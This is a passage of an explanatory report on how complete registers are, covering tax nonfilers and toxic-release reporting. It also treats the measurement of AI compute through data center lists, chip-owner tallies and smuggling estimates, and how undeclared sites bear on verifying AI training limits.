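Surveys tend to miss small sources and places that nobody monitors, so the unlocated units may have quite different causes from the located ones. Dividing the unlocated units in the same proportions as the located ones could therefore be wrong.

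In this example, the ranges are narrow enough to rank the two failures, because misreporting hides at least 45 units and nonfiling at most 45. An error of 10 units in the measured total would make them too wide to do so, because the unlocated part could then be as large as 40 units and nonfiling could hide up to 55.

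## Who fails to file, and which failure costs more

Air measurements can show how much is missing from a register, but not who failed to file or why. A regulator needs to know both, because it should send a letter to a small firm that has never heard of the rule but investigate a large one that is hiding.

*Regulatory Traffic Jams* (Ruhl, Salzman and Song, 2002) describes two accounts of why firms break environmental rules. In one, firms break a rule when they expect the penalty to be less than the cost of complying. In the other, most firms are willing to comply, but the rules are unclear or keep changing. The expected penalty was low, because US environmental law covered about eight million entities, and in a good year inspectors reached about 2% of them and took action against 0.16%.

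### Small facilities that did not know the rule

Brehm and Hamilton (1996), in *Noncompliance in Environmental Reporting*, tested whether ignorance of the rule or evasion better explained why some Minnesota facilities failed to report to the Toxics Release Inventory in 1991. Characteristics that suggest ignorance explained the failures better than characteristics that suggest evasion. The facilities that failed to report tended to be small and to release or transfer small amounts of toxic chemicals.

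*Managerial incentives for compliance with environmental information disclosure programs* (Evans, Gilpatric and colleagues, 2006) reports that firms with the largest sales were less likely to violate, which Brehm and Hamilton attribute to their having environmental staff. Violations were also less likely among subsidiaries of larger companies, perhaps because they could use the parent's lawyers, and among facilities that generated the smallest amounts of hazardous waste, for which compliance probably cost little. The typical nonfiler seems to have been a small independent business that was not among the very smallest waste generators.

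Evans and colleagues point out that a parent company's staff also make filing cheaper, so cost explains the result for subsidiaries as well as ignorance does. An owner who knows the rule but skips the form because it is expensive is evading it, so the evidence for ignorance is weaker than it first looks.

The size of the nonfilers matters more here than their motives. Ruhl and colleagues quote a review that describes the Minnesota study's compliance rate as similar to the 75% other researchers found for paper mills' compliance with water pollution limits. Evans and colleagues cite GAO's 1991 work, which also produced the count of 10,000 missing facilities, as suggesting that about a third of facilities failed to report in the early years. If 75% of facilities filed and left out 10% of their releases, nonfilers would need to average more than 30% of a filer's releases to hide more than the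 filers did. "Small amounts" could easily mean less than that, but the finding gives no ratio.

New firms are another source of nonfilers. Andarge (2020), in *The Role of Information in Policy Implementation*, notes that 7% to 8% of US manufacturing firms enter or leave the industry each year, so a regulator's list goes out of date quickly. In 2005, EPA's inspector general found that six major programs should have covered 35% more entities than EPA's enforcement database contained, which means the database held about 74% of them. Entities missing from the database had not necessarily failed to file, but in Andarge's model, a firm that thinks the regulator is unlikely to find it puts off complying until it receives a warning.

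### Inferring nonfilers that nobody caught

Brehm and Hamilton had records of facilities that filed and of violators that regulators had detected, but not of violators that escaped detection. To account for the undetected violators, they adapted detection controlled estimation, which jointly estimates the chance of a violation and the chance of its detection. They added a third unknown, coverage, or whether the rule applied to the facility at all.

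Let k be the chance that the rule covers a facility, v the chance that a covered facility fails to file, and d the chance that regulators catch a nonfiler. Ignoring voluntary filings, every facility then falls into one of three groups:

filed = k × (1 − v)

caught = k × v × d

neither = (1 − k) + k × v × (1 − d)

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 facilities filed and regulators caught 20 nonfilers. The other 680 include both facilities that had no duty to file and nonfilers that nobody caught. The number of nonfilers depends entirely on d.

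| Chance that regulators catch a nonfiler | Nonfilers | Facilities the rule covers | Share of those that did not file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 340 | 12% |
| 20% | 100 | 400 | 25% |
| 5% | 400 | 700 | 57% |

All three rows fit the same data. To choose between them, the researcher needs a factor that changes the chance of detection but not the chance of a violation. For example, suppose inspectors visit all 500 facilities in one district and catch 50 nonfilers. In a second district with 500 similar facilities, they make few visits and catch five. If the two districts are alike, another 45 nonfilers went undetected in the second.

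Usually no district has been searched completely, so the comparison shows only that detection was 10 times as likely in one place as in the other. The researcher must then assume either the highest detection rate or the mathematical form of the relationship. The IRS makes the first assumption when it uses this method to correct its audits for undetected income, by treating its most successful examiners as the standard.

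The estimate will be wrong if inspections also affect filing. Suppose the heavy inspections in the first district had persuaded half of the would-be nonfilers there to file. The second district would then have about 100 nonfilers, and 95 would have escaped instead of 45. Andarge's data suggest this effect is real. Maryland farms that were more likely to be on the state's list were also more likely to file the nutrient plans the law required. Detection can also depend on the inspectors' incentives. Konisky and Reenock, who used the same method to study the US Clean Air Act, argue that community mobilization affects whether officials report violations.

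Researchers must also assume that nonfilers who weren't caught behave like caught nonfilers with the same recorded characteristics. This is a particular problem when studying motives, because a firm that deliberately evades a rule may try to avoid being found, while one that has never heard of the rule has no reason to hide. If the data don't capture that difference, the evidence will overstate the role of ignorance.

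### The US tax gap

Tax is the best-documented case in which a government has estimated the cost of both failing to file and filing falsely. The IRS published its projection for tax year 2022 in October 2024.

| Part of the tax gap | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Underreporting on returns filed on time | $539 billion | 77% |
| Tax reported on time but not paid on time | $94 billion | 14% |
| Nonfiling | $63 billion | 9% |
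| Total | $696 billion | 100% |

Late payment is neither misreporting nor nonfiling, since the return is filed on time and the amount on it is not in dispute. Excluding late payment leaves $602 billion, of which nonfiling accounts for about 10%.

*Ghosts in the Income Tax Machinery* (Erard, Langetieg and colleagues, 2020) describes the method for estimating individual nonfiling. For people who file late, the analysts start with the return that eventually arrived. They add any income that employers or banks reported but the taxpayer left out, check that the person had to file, and calculate the tax. They then subtract credits and whatever the person had already paid, mostly through wage withholding, to get the balance at the deadline.

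People who never file leave no return to start from, so the analysts look for people who appear on forms from employers and other payers but not on any return. They take age from Social Security records and estimate marital status, dependents and deductions. They also assign self-employment income to some of these people, because payers generally don't report it. They then calculate the tax and subtract earlier payments. Like the IRS's own searches for nonfilers, this method misses people who work only for cash.

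The analysts add up only positive balances, although many nonfilers are owed money. For 2010, late filers as a whole were due a refund of $6.4 billion. For 2011 to 2013, the nonfiling gap averaged $37.4 billion a year, and people who never filed owed $25.3 billion of that. Each year from 2001 to 2013, 10% to 12% of people required to file missed the deadline, and 6.5% to 8% never filed.

The gap is also highly concentrated. In 2010, the 10% of nonfilers with the largest balances owed 63.7% of the total. A small random sample of nonfilers could therefore miss most of the money owed, as in the example of the plant that emitted 400 units.

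The IRS usually links tax records to census survey answers, but it could not do this for every year the projections needed, so it used only tax records and other government data. The IRS says the two methods have given similar results over time.

Auditors have several criticisms of the IRS's tax gap estimates. Besides the missing estimate for corporations, GAO notes that the estate tax figure covers only returns that arrived late, so it excludes estates that never file. The IRS also publishes no margin of error for any part of the tax gap, because it has no good way to combine the errors of its different methods, and it leaves out tax on illegal income. According to the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes, a TIGTA audit of the estimates found that the IRS was probably missing more revenue, largely because of its methods for underreporting and nonfiling.

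The nonfiling figure can change a lot between releases. The IRS (2023) projected $77 billion for tax year 2021, and its next projection was $14 billion lower. Projected underreporting fell by only $3 billion. Some of the fall in nonfiling may be real, but without a margin of error nobody can tell how much.

Even so, misreporting almost certainly costs more than nonfiling in the US tax system. The true nonfiling gap would have to be more than eight times the $63 billion estimate for nonfiling to cost more. Without the correction for undetected income, underreporting by individuals in 2014 to 2016 was still $145 billion a year, nearly four times the nonfiling gap of a few years earlier.

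There is no newer figure. The IRS planned to publish estimates for tax year 2023 in fall 2025, but its release schedule marks them as delayed. Johnson reports in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the head of the IRS was reviewing the data and methods to find out how much of the gap was "addressable". The underreporting figure in the 2022 projection comes largely from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016.

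### Why some taxpayers become ghosts

Economists call people who fail to file a required tax return "ghosts", after a British term for people the tax authority has no record of. Most theories of tax evasion cover only how much income filers report. *Searching for Ghosts* (Erard and Ho, 1999) added the choice not to file.

Suppose someone owes tax T but is willing to pay only R. This person can file a return that understates income, or can pay R in advance and not file. For someone who cares only about the average cost, the two choices compare as follows:

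cost of filing falsely = R + p₁ × s₁ × (T − R) + b

cost of not filing = R + p₂ × s₂ × (T − R)

Here p₁ is the chance of being caught for misreporting, and s₁ is the back tax and penalty on each unpaid dollar. The corresponding terms for nonfiling are p₂ and s₂, and b is the time and expense of completing a return. If the risks and penalties are equal and filing takes no time or money, the two costs are the same. Tax evaders therefore stop filing and become ghosts only when the form is a burden, or when nonfiling carries a lower risk or a lower penalty than a false return.

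Past nonfiling makes it harder to start filing again. A new return gives the tax authority a current address and a reason to ask about earlier years. The US sets no time limit on back taxes and civil penalties for nonfilers, but generally has only three years to pursue filers who underreported.

In *Auditing with ‘ghosts’*, Cowell and Gordon (1996) asked how a tax authority should choose which firms to audit for sales tax. In their model, a firm can make all its sales legally, divide them between the legal market and an informal one, or sell only informally and become a ghost. They compared random audits with a cut-off rule, under which the authority audits every firm that declares sales below a set amount and no firm that declares more.

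If every firm files, a cut-off rule works well, because a firm that wants to avoid an audit has to declare at least the cut-off amount and pay tax on it. But ghosts don't file, so they declare nothing. Suppose the tax rate is 10%, the cut-off is $500,000, and a firm has sales of $600,000. Declaring just enough to avoid an audit costs the firm $50,000. If it doesn't file, and has a 20% chance of being found and paying twice the $60,000 it owes, its expected cost is $24,000, so the rule gives it a reason not to file.

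Random audits don't create this incentive, because a low declaration doesn't make an audit more likely. *Auditing ghosts by prosperity signals* (Yaniv 2003) reports Cowell and Gordon's finding that random audits can therefore do better than the cut-off rule when ghosts exist. The same problem could arise on any register whose inspectors visit only entities with suspicious filings, because filing is then riskier than not filing.

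Random audits of filers still don't find ghosts. Yaniv considers looking for signs of wealth instead, such as an expensive house whose owner has filed no return. In Israel, many wage earners don't have to file, but one who buys a new car is likely to receive a letter asking them to report three years of income. In Yaniv's model, this approach works if living in an expensive house rather than a cheap one is worth more to people than the tax they would evade by moving. If the expensive house is worth $20,000 a year more to its owner and the tax is $15,000, the owner stays and the authority can find them. If the tax is $30,000, the owner is better off moving to a cheap house and staying hidden. Auditing people at random, whatever they own, can then raise more money than targeting owners of expensive houses.

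### What searches for ghosts have found

Erard and Ho had unusually good data. For tax year 1988, IRS agents searched for 23,286 people, sampled from the 83 million with no record of a return, and located 18,689. Most of those they found had no duty to file or had filed late, but agents obtained overdue returns from 3,549 and audited 2,195 of those in detail.

The people located represented only 57% of the 83 million, because those hardest to find each represented more of the population. To estimate the rest, Erard and Ho calculated each person's chance of being located from five facts, including age and whether the person had filed the year before. They then gave more weight to located ghosts who had been hard to find, much as NASS does with farms. They estimated that 7.9 million required returns were missing.

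On average, filers had more than two and a half times the income of nonfilers. Nonfilers were more often self-employed, and mechanics, laborers, service station workers and insurance agents were less likely to file than accountants or executives. For people with incomes near the filing threshold, each extra hour needed to complete a return raised the chance of not filing by about two percentage points. The nonfilers whom agents could locate owed about 82% of the unpaid tax.

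That last figure depends on the weighting. Nobody examined the incomes of nonfilers the agents failed to find, so Erard and Ho in effect gave them the incomes of located nonfilers with similar records. A rich nonfiler who left no trace would therefore be counted as having an ordinary income.

People who file one year tend to file the next, and Erard and Ho concluded that a ghost who starts filing is likely to continue. The later study by Erard and colleagues found that filing a return for the previous year raised the chance of filing on time by 45 percentage points. But it also found that one-time financial incentives had only a temporary effect, so bringing people onto a register once may not keep them there.

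### The Detroit experiment

Detroit taxes the income of its residents and of people who work there. Financial Advisor's *How Detroit Deadbeats Taught Tax Collectors That Threats Really Work* reports that an estimated 46% of taxpayers had not filed their 2014 returns by the due date. The city had not carried out an audit or tax investigation in more than a decade.

Meiselman (2018), in *Ghostbusting in Detroit*, tested what makes nonfilers respond. The city sent a randomly chosen version of a letter to each of 7,142 residents it suspected of not filing and of owing at least $350. Of those who received a basic letter asking for a return, 3% responded. Stating the legal penalty, a $500 fine and 90 days in jail, raised the response rate to 10%.

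Letters that stated the person's federal income, which showed that the city had information about them, raised the response rate by 63%, to about 5%. Letters that combined the stated income with the threat worked less well than letters with the threat alone. Enclosing a blank return also helped, but an appeal to civic pride had no clear effect. Meiselman found no sign that the letters led recipients' neighbors to file.

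Ignorance alone doesn't explain the results very well. The basic letter told people that the city wanted a return, and 97% of them did nothing. But some may not have known that failing to file was a crime until they read the threat. It is also unclear how many of the 90% who ignored the threat had to file, because the city only suspected that they did. An estimator who treated responses as a count of nonfilers would have found three times as many with the threat as with the basic letter, although the two letters differed by only one sentence.

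Other nonfilers may need only a reminder. *Reminders & Recidivism* (Guyton, Manoli and colleagues, 2016) reports two randomized trials among lower-income Americans in which a single reminder increased filing. Some recipients filed to claim refunds or credits, so they had been losing money by not filing.

Detroit then began taking nonfilers to court. Officials noticed that only one in five residents of several expensive apartment buildings had filed, and persuaded a judge to order the landlords to provide tenant information. The number of residents filing more than doubled in a year. The city had also introduced electronic filing, and the state had taken over processing returns, so enforcement may not explain the whole increase.

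### Comparing the two costs

The earlier formula for which failure hides more used relative sizes. With actual amounts, an analyst can simply compare two products:

nonfilers × average amount each one hides

filers × average amount each one leaves out

Erard and Ho report IRS estimates that nonfilers left $11 billion of US income tax unpaid in 1988, while filers left $73 billion unpaid. With 7.9 million nonfilers and 110 million filers, that is about $1,400 per nonfiler and $660 per filer. Filers accounted for more of the unpaid tax because there were 14 times as many of them. Nonfiling would have cost more only if the average nonfiler had owed over $9,200.

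The amounts must measure only what is lost when someone fails to file. Ghosts' unpaid tax is much less than their total tax, because employers had already withheld part of it. Emissions have no equivalent of withholding, so all of a nonfiler's emissions go unreported.

Where researchers have measured the average size of missing entities, it has been smaller than that of the others.

| Register | Average missing entity compared with the others | Measured by |
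|---|---|---|
| US Census of Agriculture, 2022 | About one-sixth | Land |
| US income tax, 1988 | Less than 40% | Income |
| UK Register of Overseas Entities, 2023 | A little under half | Number of properties |

These ratios are good evidence about people who neglect a rule but much weaker evidence about people who deliberately evade it. The next question is therefore whether the largest entities have a reason to avoid registering.

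Large entities mostly have reasons to file with the toxic release and tax registers. A large factory has staff who know the rules, and it is hard for inspectors to overlook. Large employers report their workers' wages to the IRS, and Johnson notes that taxpayers declare wages with 99% accuracy, compared with about 45% for income that nobody else reports. The incentive changes when the filing itself harms the filer, especially one with more to hide.

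### When the most important entities are few

Ownership registers are a hard test for this rule because they exist partly to expose the few owners who may be hiding criminal or sanctioned wealth. On the UK's overseas-owner register, the owners of 10% of properties were missing, and the owners of 25% had registered without giving essential information. Incomplete filing was therefore the larger failure by number of properties. Nonfiling would be worse only if the average property missing from the register mattered more than two and a half times as much as the average one with an incomplete filing.

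That is quite possible. Suppose 100 of the 152,000 properties belong to people under sanctions, and 60 of those 100 are off the register. For an investigator looking for those people, nonfiling is the worse failure, whatever the owners of the other 151,900 did. When a few entities matter most, the averages in the rule help little, and the analyst has to work out what those few would do.

Erard and Ho's comparison applies here, with exposure in place of the tax bill. An owner who fails to register risks being found by anyone who matches the land records against the register, while one who registers can state, without verification, that the company has no beneficial owner. A false filing therefore looks safer than none, even though Companies House has collected few of its fines for nonfiling. The owners with the most to hide may well have filed, and only checks on the filings themselves would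 find them.

The answer can be the opposite for another register. If no independent list names the entity and filing leads to inspections, a large operator with something to hide is better off not registering. The makers of illegal CFC-11 had even less choice, because production was banned and filing truthfully would have meant admitting to it.

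## How much AI compute is missing from public lists

As of December 2026, no government appears to keep a mandatory register of AI computing capacity, so operators of AI data centers do not yet have to choose between reporting their capacity and hiding it. The closest records cover other things. The EU register of data centers does not ask for the number or type of AI chips, and local permits in the US often list a site's backup generators. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that China's national total reached 788 EFLOPS by June 2025, which equals about 800,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Outsiders can't match that total against another list because it does not identify individual sites.

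So far, registers of AI chips exist only as proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven include a registry of chip locations. Until one exists, the best way to test how complete a list of AI sites can be is to examine a list built by outsiders. The research institute Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI data centers and estimates how much of the world's AI computing capacity it covers.

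### Finding and measuring the sites

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, researchers look for data centers by starting with news reports, company announcements, social media and other databases. If a report names only a county, they search satellite images of it. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large area of freshly cleared land there, with buildings that matched a known Amazon site in Indiana. They also came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites while searching for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio.

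A data center looks much like a warehouse from above, so the researchers look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation in the same place. They count the cooling units and fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and from that how much electricity the computers inside draw. They divide this figure by the power that one chip and its share of the supporting hardware use to get the number of chips. They then convert chips of different kinds to H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one H100.

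Each step can go wrong. The researchers usually don't know which chips a building holds, so they assume it holds the kinds its owner was buying one quarter earlier. The true cooling capacity could be half or double what their model predicts. The estimates fell between 77% and 118% of a reference figure in test cases, but the researchers had tuned the model on the same data, so its errors elsewhere may be larger. When they mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the model doesn't cover them.

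### From a list of sites to a coverage rate

To estimate quantity coverage, the researchers divide the total computing capacity of the listed sites by their estimate of the capacity of all AI chips sold worldwide. Nobody can calculate count coverage, the share of AI data centers that are listed, because nobody knows how many exist.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales explains how Epoch estimates the denominator. Nvidia, the largest seller, reports its AI computing revenue every quarter. Epoch splits that revenue among chip models and divides each model's share by its estimated price. If a model brought in $100 billion at $25,000 a chip, Nvidia sold 4 million of them. For Google, which designs its own chips, Epoch starts from what Google pays Broadcom to produce them.

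Cottier (2026), in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, reports that listed sites had 5.2 million H100-equivalents in operation on March 31, 2026, and that 20.2 million had been sold through the end of 2025. Listed capacity was therefore 26% of sales. The sales count stops three months earlier because chips take time to install.

| Date | Sites listed | Estimated share of global AI compute |
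|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | About 15% |
| March 2026 | Not given | 26% |
| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| December 3, 2026 | Nearly 100 | 46% (90% interval: 30% to 79%) |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which compared 2.5 million H100-equivalents at 13 US sites with roughly 15 million delivered worldwide. The September figure is from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

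The December interval for coverage runs from 30% to 79%, and errors in the estimates for individual sites probably explain little of that width. Cottier expects a typical site's estimate to be within a factor of 1.5 of the truth 80% of the time. If these errors were independent across 96 sites of equal size, most would cancel, and the total would be within about 5% of the truth 90% of the time. A few sites are much larger than the rest, so the errors cancel less than this, but still too much to produce such a wide interval.

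Errors that affect many sites at once don't cancel out. For example, a wrong figure for the power that supporting hardware uses would shift the estimates for every site where the researchers infer the number of chips from power. The denominator also has errors. Nvidia said it had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, while Epoch AI's model gave an estimate of 2.54 million, about 15% fewer.

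The coverage estimate also depends heavily on the assumed delay before installation, because the stock of chips is growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If cumulative sales grew at that rate, the stock sold by September 2025 was about 16 million H100-equivalents. The March coverage would therefore have been 32% with a delay of six months instead of three, and about 20% with no delay.

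### Why coverage rose

Coverage tripled in 13 months mainly because the researchers searched for more sites. At the same growth rate, about 40 million H100-equivalents had been sold by September 2026, the cutoff for the December estimate if the delay is still three months. By Epoch AI's figures, the five largest listed sites hold 4.4 million in total, and the fifth holds 637,000. Even if the original 13 sites were still the 13 largest, the other eight could hold no more than 637,000 each, so all 13 could hold at most 9.5 million, or about 24% of the total. At least 22 of the 31 percentage points of added coverage must therefore have come from sites added later.

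Some of those sites opened during the year, but a new site raises coverage only after someone finds it. The world's stock probably grew by about a fifth between the September and December estimates, so the list had to grow as much just to keep coverage at 44%. The rise from 44% to 46% is much too small, given the interval, to show that the list grew faster than the stock.

The list mostly includes large data centers, with a lower size threshold outside the US, and with some exceptions it leaves out those that began operating before 2024. It was never meant to reach 100%, because the denominator also includes the chips in these smaller and older sites. They are missing from the list much as entities below a reporting threshold are missing from a register. Epoch AI notes that the many data centers under 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute.

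For the same reason, "unlisted" does not mean "hidden". 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* correctly quoted the November 2025 figure, 15%, as the share that the list covered. The technology site TechSpot, drawing on the same material, called that 15% a "hidden subset", but it was the part the researchers had found. About 85% was not on their list, and most of that was capacity they had not yet looked for. Koopmanschap and Barten make a different error, applying the percentage to a later total. They write that the listed facilities house 15% of 20.2 million chips, which would be 3 million, but the 15% was a share of the earlier, smaller stock.

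### Tracing chips to their owners

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) describes a separate tally, in which researchers divided the same sales total among buyers using company disclosures, capital spending and analysts' estimates. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's summary, they traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Epoch AI reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the total.

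This is a much higher share than the site list covered, using the same denominator. In March 2026 the listed sites held 5.2 million H100-equivalents, so at least 10.5 million more had a named owner but no address on the list. Some of these chips were probably still waiting to be installed. The rest were in buildings that the researchers had not found or had not looked for, and most belonged to some of the world's best-known companies.

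Of the other 4.5 million H100-equivalents, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to everyone else. The researchers have not yet divided the Chinese share by company. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says the larger group likely includes smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI, projects backed by governments outside the US, businesses that buy their own chips, and scientific laboratories. The cloud company CoreWeave probably had more compute at the end of 2025 than Elon Musk's xAI, which had roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents. CoreWeave alone may therefore account for a fifth or more of the 3.36 million.

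Any mistake in the named owners' shares also ends up in this remainder. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the "other" category mistakenly included Oracle's Nvidia chips until April 15, which inflated it by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 30% of its present size. Anyone who used the category to measure unknown owners before then would have included Oracle, one of the world's largest cloud companies.

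Koopmanschap and Barten use the tally to estimate an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. They expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for, which they take as the bound. This is useful because it rules out a secret owner with, say, 5 million, but the bound is much less certain than it looks. Compared with Nvidia's own figures, the sales model counted too few Blackwell chips and slightly too many of the previous generation. Because a Blackwell chip is equivalent to about two and a half H100s, the net shortfall was about 850,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much as the bound.

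The limit also applies only to owners that nobody has identified. Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, but that total doesn't show how many buildings they are in or whether any of those buildings are secret. It also doesn't show who uses the chips, because the tally assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. A chip can also leave its recorded owner without changing the tally, for example through smuggling.

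### Estimates of smuggled chips

The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock but roughly a third of China's. Nvidia sold these chips before anyone diverted them, so the global sales total already includes them.

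The estimate combines two calculations. One starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. About half come from one case, in which US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips. The researchers reduce the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scale it up to account for undetected smuggling. They assume a detection rate between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%.

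The unknown detection rate matters as much here as it did for the number of uncaught nonfilers in the previous section. If all 300,000 were real, an 80% detection rate would imply 375,000 in total, and a 10% rate would imply 3 million. Research on tax evasion and corporate fraud influenced the assumed rate, because there is little direct evidence for chips.

The second calculation starts from the market inside China. The researchers multiply the number of sellers by the chips each one handles, then add an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. For 2024 they assume 38 to 150 sellers and roughly 200 to 12,000 chips per seller. This method gives 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, compared with 530,000 from the allegations.

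| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

The agreement in the table is weaker evidence than it seems because the estimates are not independent. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk built on the estimate from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about the number and size of sellers in 2024 from CNAS as well. The original evidence is also thin. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS calls the data patchy and likely unreliable.

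Customs records are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. The difference makes the lowest estimates harder to believe, though it doesn't prove smuggling, because trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons.

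### Checking a national register with a chip balance

Journalists have already compared the number of chips delivered to one company with the number at its sites. Bloomberg, which Epoch AI quotes, reported that the Singaporean cloud provider Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. Nvidia had cataloged equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 suggests that chips are missing, but it doesn't show where they went.

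A government could check a national register of AI compute in the same way:

remainder = delivered − retired − exported − declared

Suppose a country's operators declare 7.5 million H100-equivalents, and its other records give the figures below. These numbers are invented, but the errors are about as large as current evidence suggests.

| Term | Million H100-equivalents | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 10.0 | ±1.5 |
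| Retired | 0.3 | ±0.3 |
| Exported | 0.6 | ±0.4 |
| Declared | 7.5 | ±0.2 |
| Remainder | 1.6 | ±1.6 |

"Delivered" includes imports and chips made in the country. The 15% error matches the gap between Epoch AI's count of Blackwell chips and Nvidia's. The count of delivered chips should stop about three months before the register's date, to allow time for installation. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, chips sold in the latest quarter make up a fifth of all chips ever sold. Including them would add about 2.5 million to the remainder, even if every operator had filed correctly.

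The retired term is small for now because most chips are new. Epoch AI puts a chip's typical lifespan at three to six years. At the same growth rate, chips more than three years old are about 6% of all chips delivered, and chips more than six years old are less than 1%. If deliveries stopped growing, this term would become much larger. For example, if chips lasted four years, half of all chips delivered would be retired after eight years of constant deliveries.

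Exports are harder to measure. As World Trade Atlas points out, trade codes do not distinguish AI chips from ordinary processors and computers, and smugglers don't report what they ship. The Malaysian records show how much an exporter's own figures can understate its exports. When a government fails to count chips that have left the country, its remainder will be too high, and it may search at home for chips that are abroad.

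The declared total is known exactly, but filers may report the same site twice or enter the wrong units. The error would be much larger if the register recorded only electrical power, because chips differ in efficiency. According to Epoch AI's figures, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has about 1.5 times as much computing capacity per megawatt as Amazon's data center in New Carlisle, Indiana. A register of AI compute should therefore record the number of chips of each model.

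If the four errors are independent, they combine to 1.6 million, so the remainder could be anywhere from zero to 3.2 million. The register could therefore be missing anything from none to nearly a third of the country's compute. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be 1% of deliveries, too little to notice in the remainder.

Better delivery records would help most. If chip makers gave the government the serial number and buyer of every chip, the first error might fall to 0.2 million. The remainder would then be 1.6 ± 0.6 million, so some compute would clearly be missing. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this kind of tracking feasible because few companies are involved. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. With serial numbers, inspectors could also match individual chips against the declarations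 and ask each buyer where the missing ones are.

As with unexplained emissions, even a precise remainder would combine nonfiling, misreporting and lawful absences until someone located the chips.

The balance is more informative for a small country. If such a country had received 500,000 H100-equivalents and had the same percentage errors as in the table, its remainder would be uncertain by about 80,000. A single undeclared site with 100,000 would be just large enough to detect.

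## Whether undeclared AI facilities matter more than inaccurate declarations

Compute that is missing from a register may be in a building nobody declared or in a declared one whose operator understated its capacity. The difference doesn't matter for national statistics, because the total is too low by the same amount either way. It may matter a great deal for a register that supports a limit on AI training, because inspectors have an address only for the declared building.

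The case for worrying more about undeclared facilities has four premises:

1. Inspections and monitoring reach only the sites that inspectors know about.
2. Someone who intends to break the limit will therefore prefer an unknown site, so the missing capacity is not a random sample.
3. One unknown site can be large enough to break the limit.
4. Inspectors can find and correct errors at known sites.

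All four are partly true. The last is the weakest, and the conclusion depends on it more than its supporters tend to admit.

### Equal totals, unequal uses

Suppose a country's operators declare 10 million H100-equivalents and leave out another 1%, or 100,000, spread evenly over their sites. In a second country, the declarations are exact, but one site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is undeclared. Misreporting in the first country hides the same amount of compute as nonfiling in the second.

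The missing chips are much less useful to a violator in the first country. If the 10 million are in 200 sites of equal size, each site has only 500 undeclared H100-equivalents. To use them together, a violator would need the cooperation of many owners, in buildings that inspectors already visit. The undeclared site has one owner, and its chips are probably already connected.

How much this matters depends on the limit set for training runs. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that would ban any run of more than 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations), which they calculate would take 16 H100s two years. At the same efficiency, the 500 undeclared chips at a single site in the first country would take 23 days and the 100,000 at the undeclared site less than three hours, so either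 group could break the limit. Two other proposals set the limit at 10^27 FLOP, which would take the 500 chips 64 years but the undeclared site only about four months.

The example compares scattered chips with concentrated ones as much as it compares false declarations with missing ones. If one known operator failed to declare 100,000 chips at a single site, it would have nearly the same resource as the owner of the undeclared site. The remaining difference is that inspectors would know which building to visit.

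### False declarations, undeclared use and unknown sites

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four ways an operator could break a rule on large-scale AI. The operator could describe its computing work falsely, describe it honestly and hope nobody notices that it is prohibited, use a declared cluster of chips for unreported work, or use an undeclared cluster.

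An undeclared cluster may be in a known data center. Inspectors who came to check the declared chips there might find the undeclared cluster, so this case is closer to a false declaration than to a hidden building.

Undeclared use is a separate problem, because a filing can give the correct address and number of chips but omit what the chips are doing. Epoch AI, quoted by 404 Media, says of its own list of data centers that even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who uses it or how much. A register that records only capacity therefore cannot reveal undeclared use, even if every entry is accurate.

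### What inspectors can learn without an address

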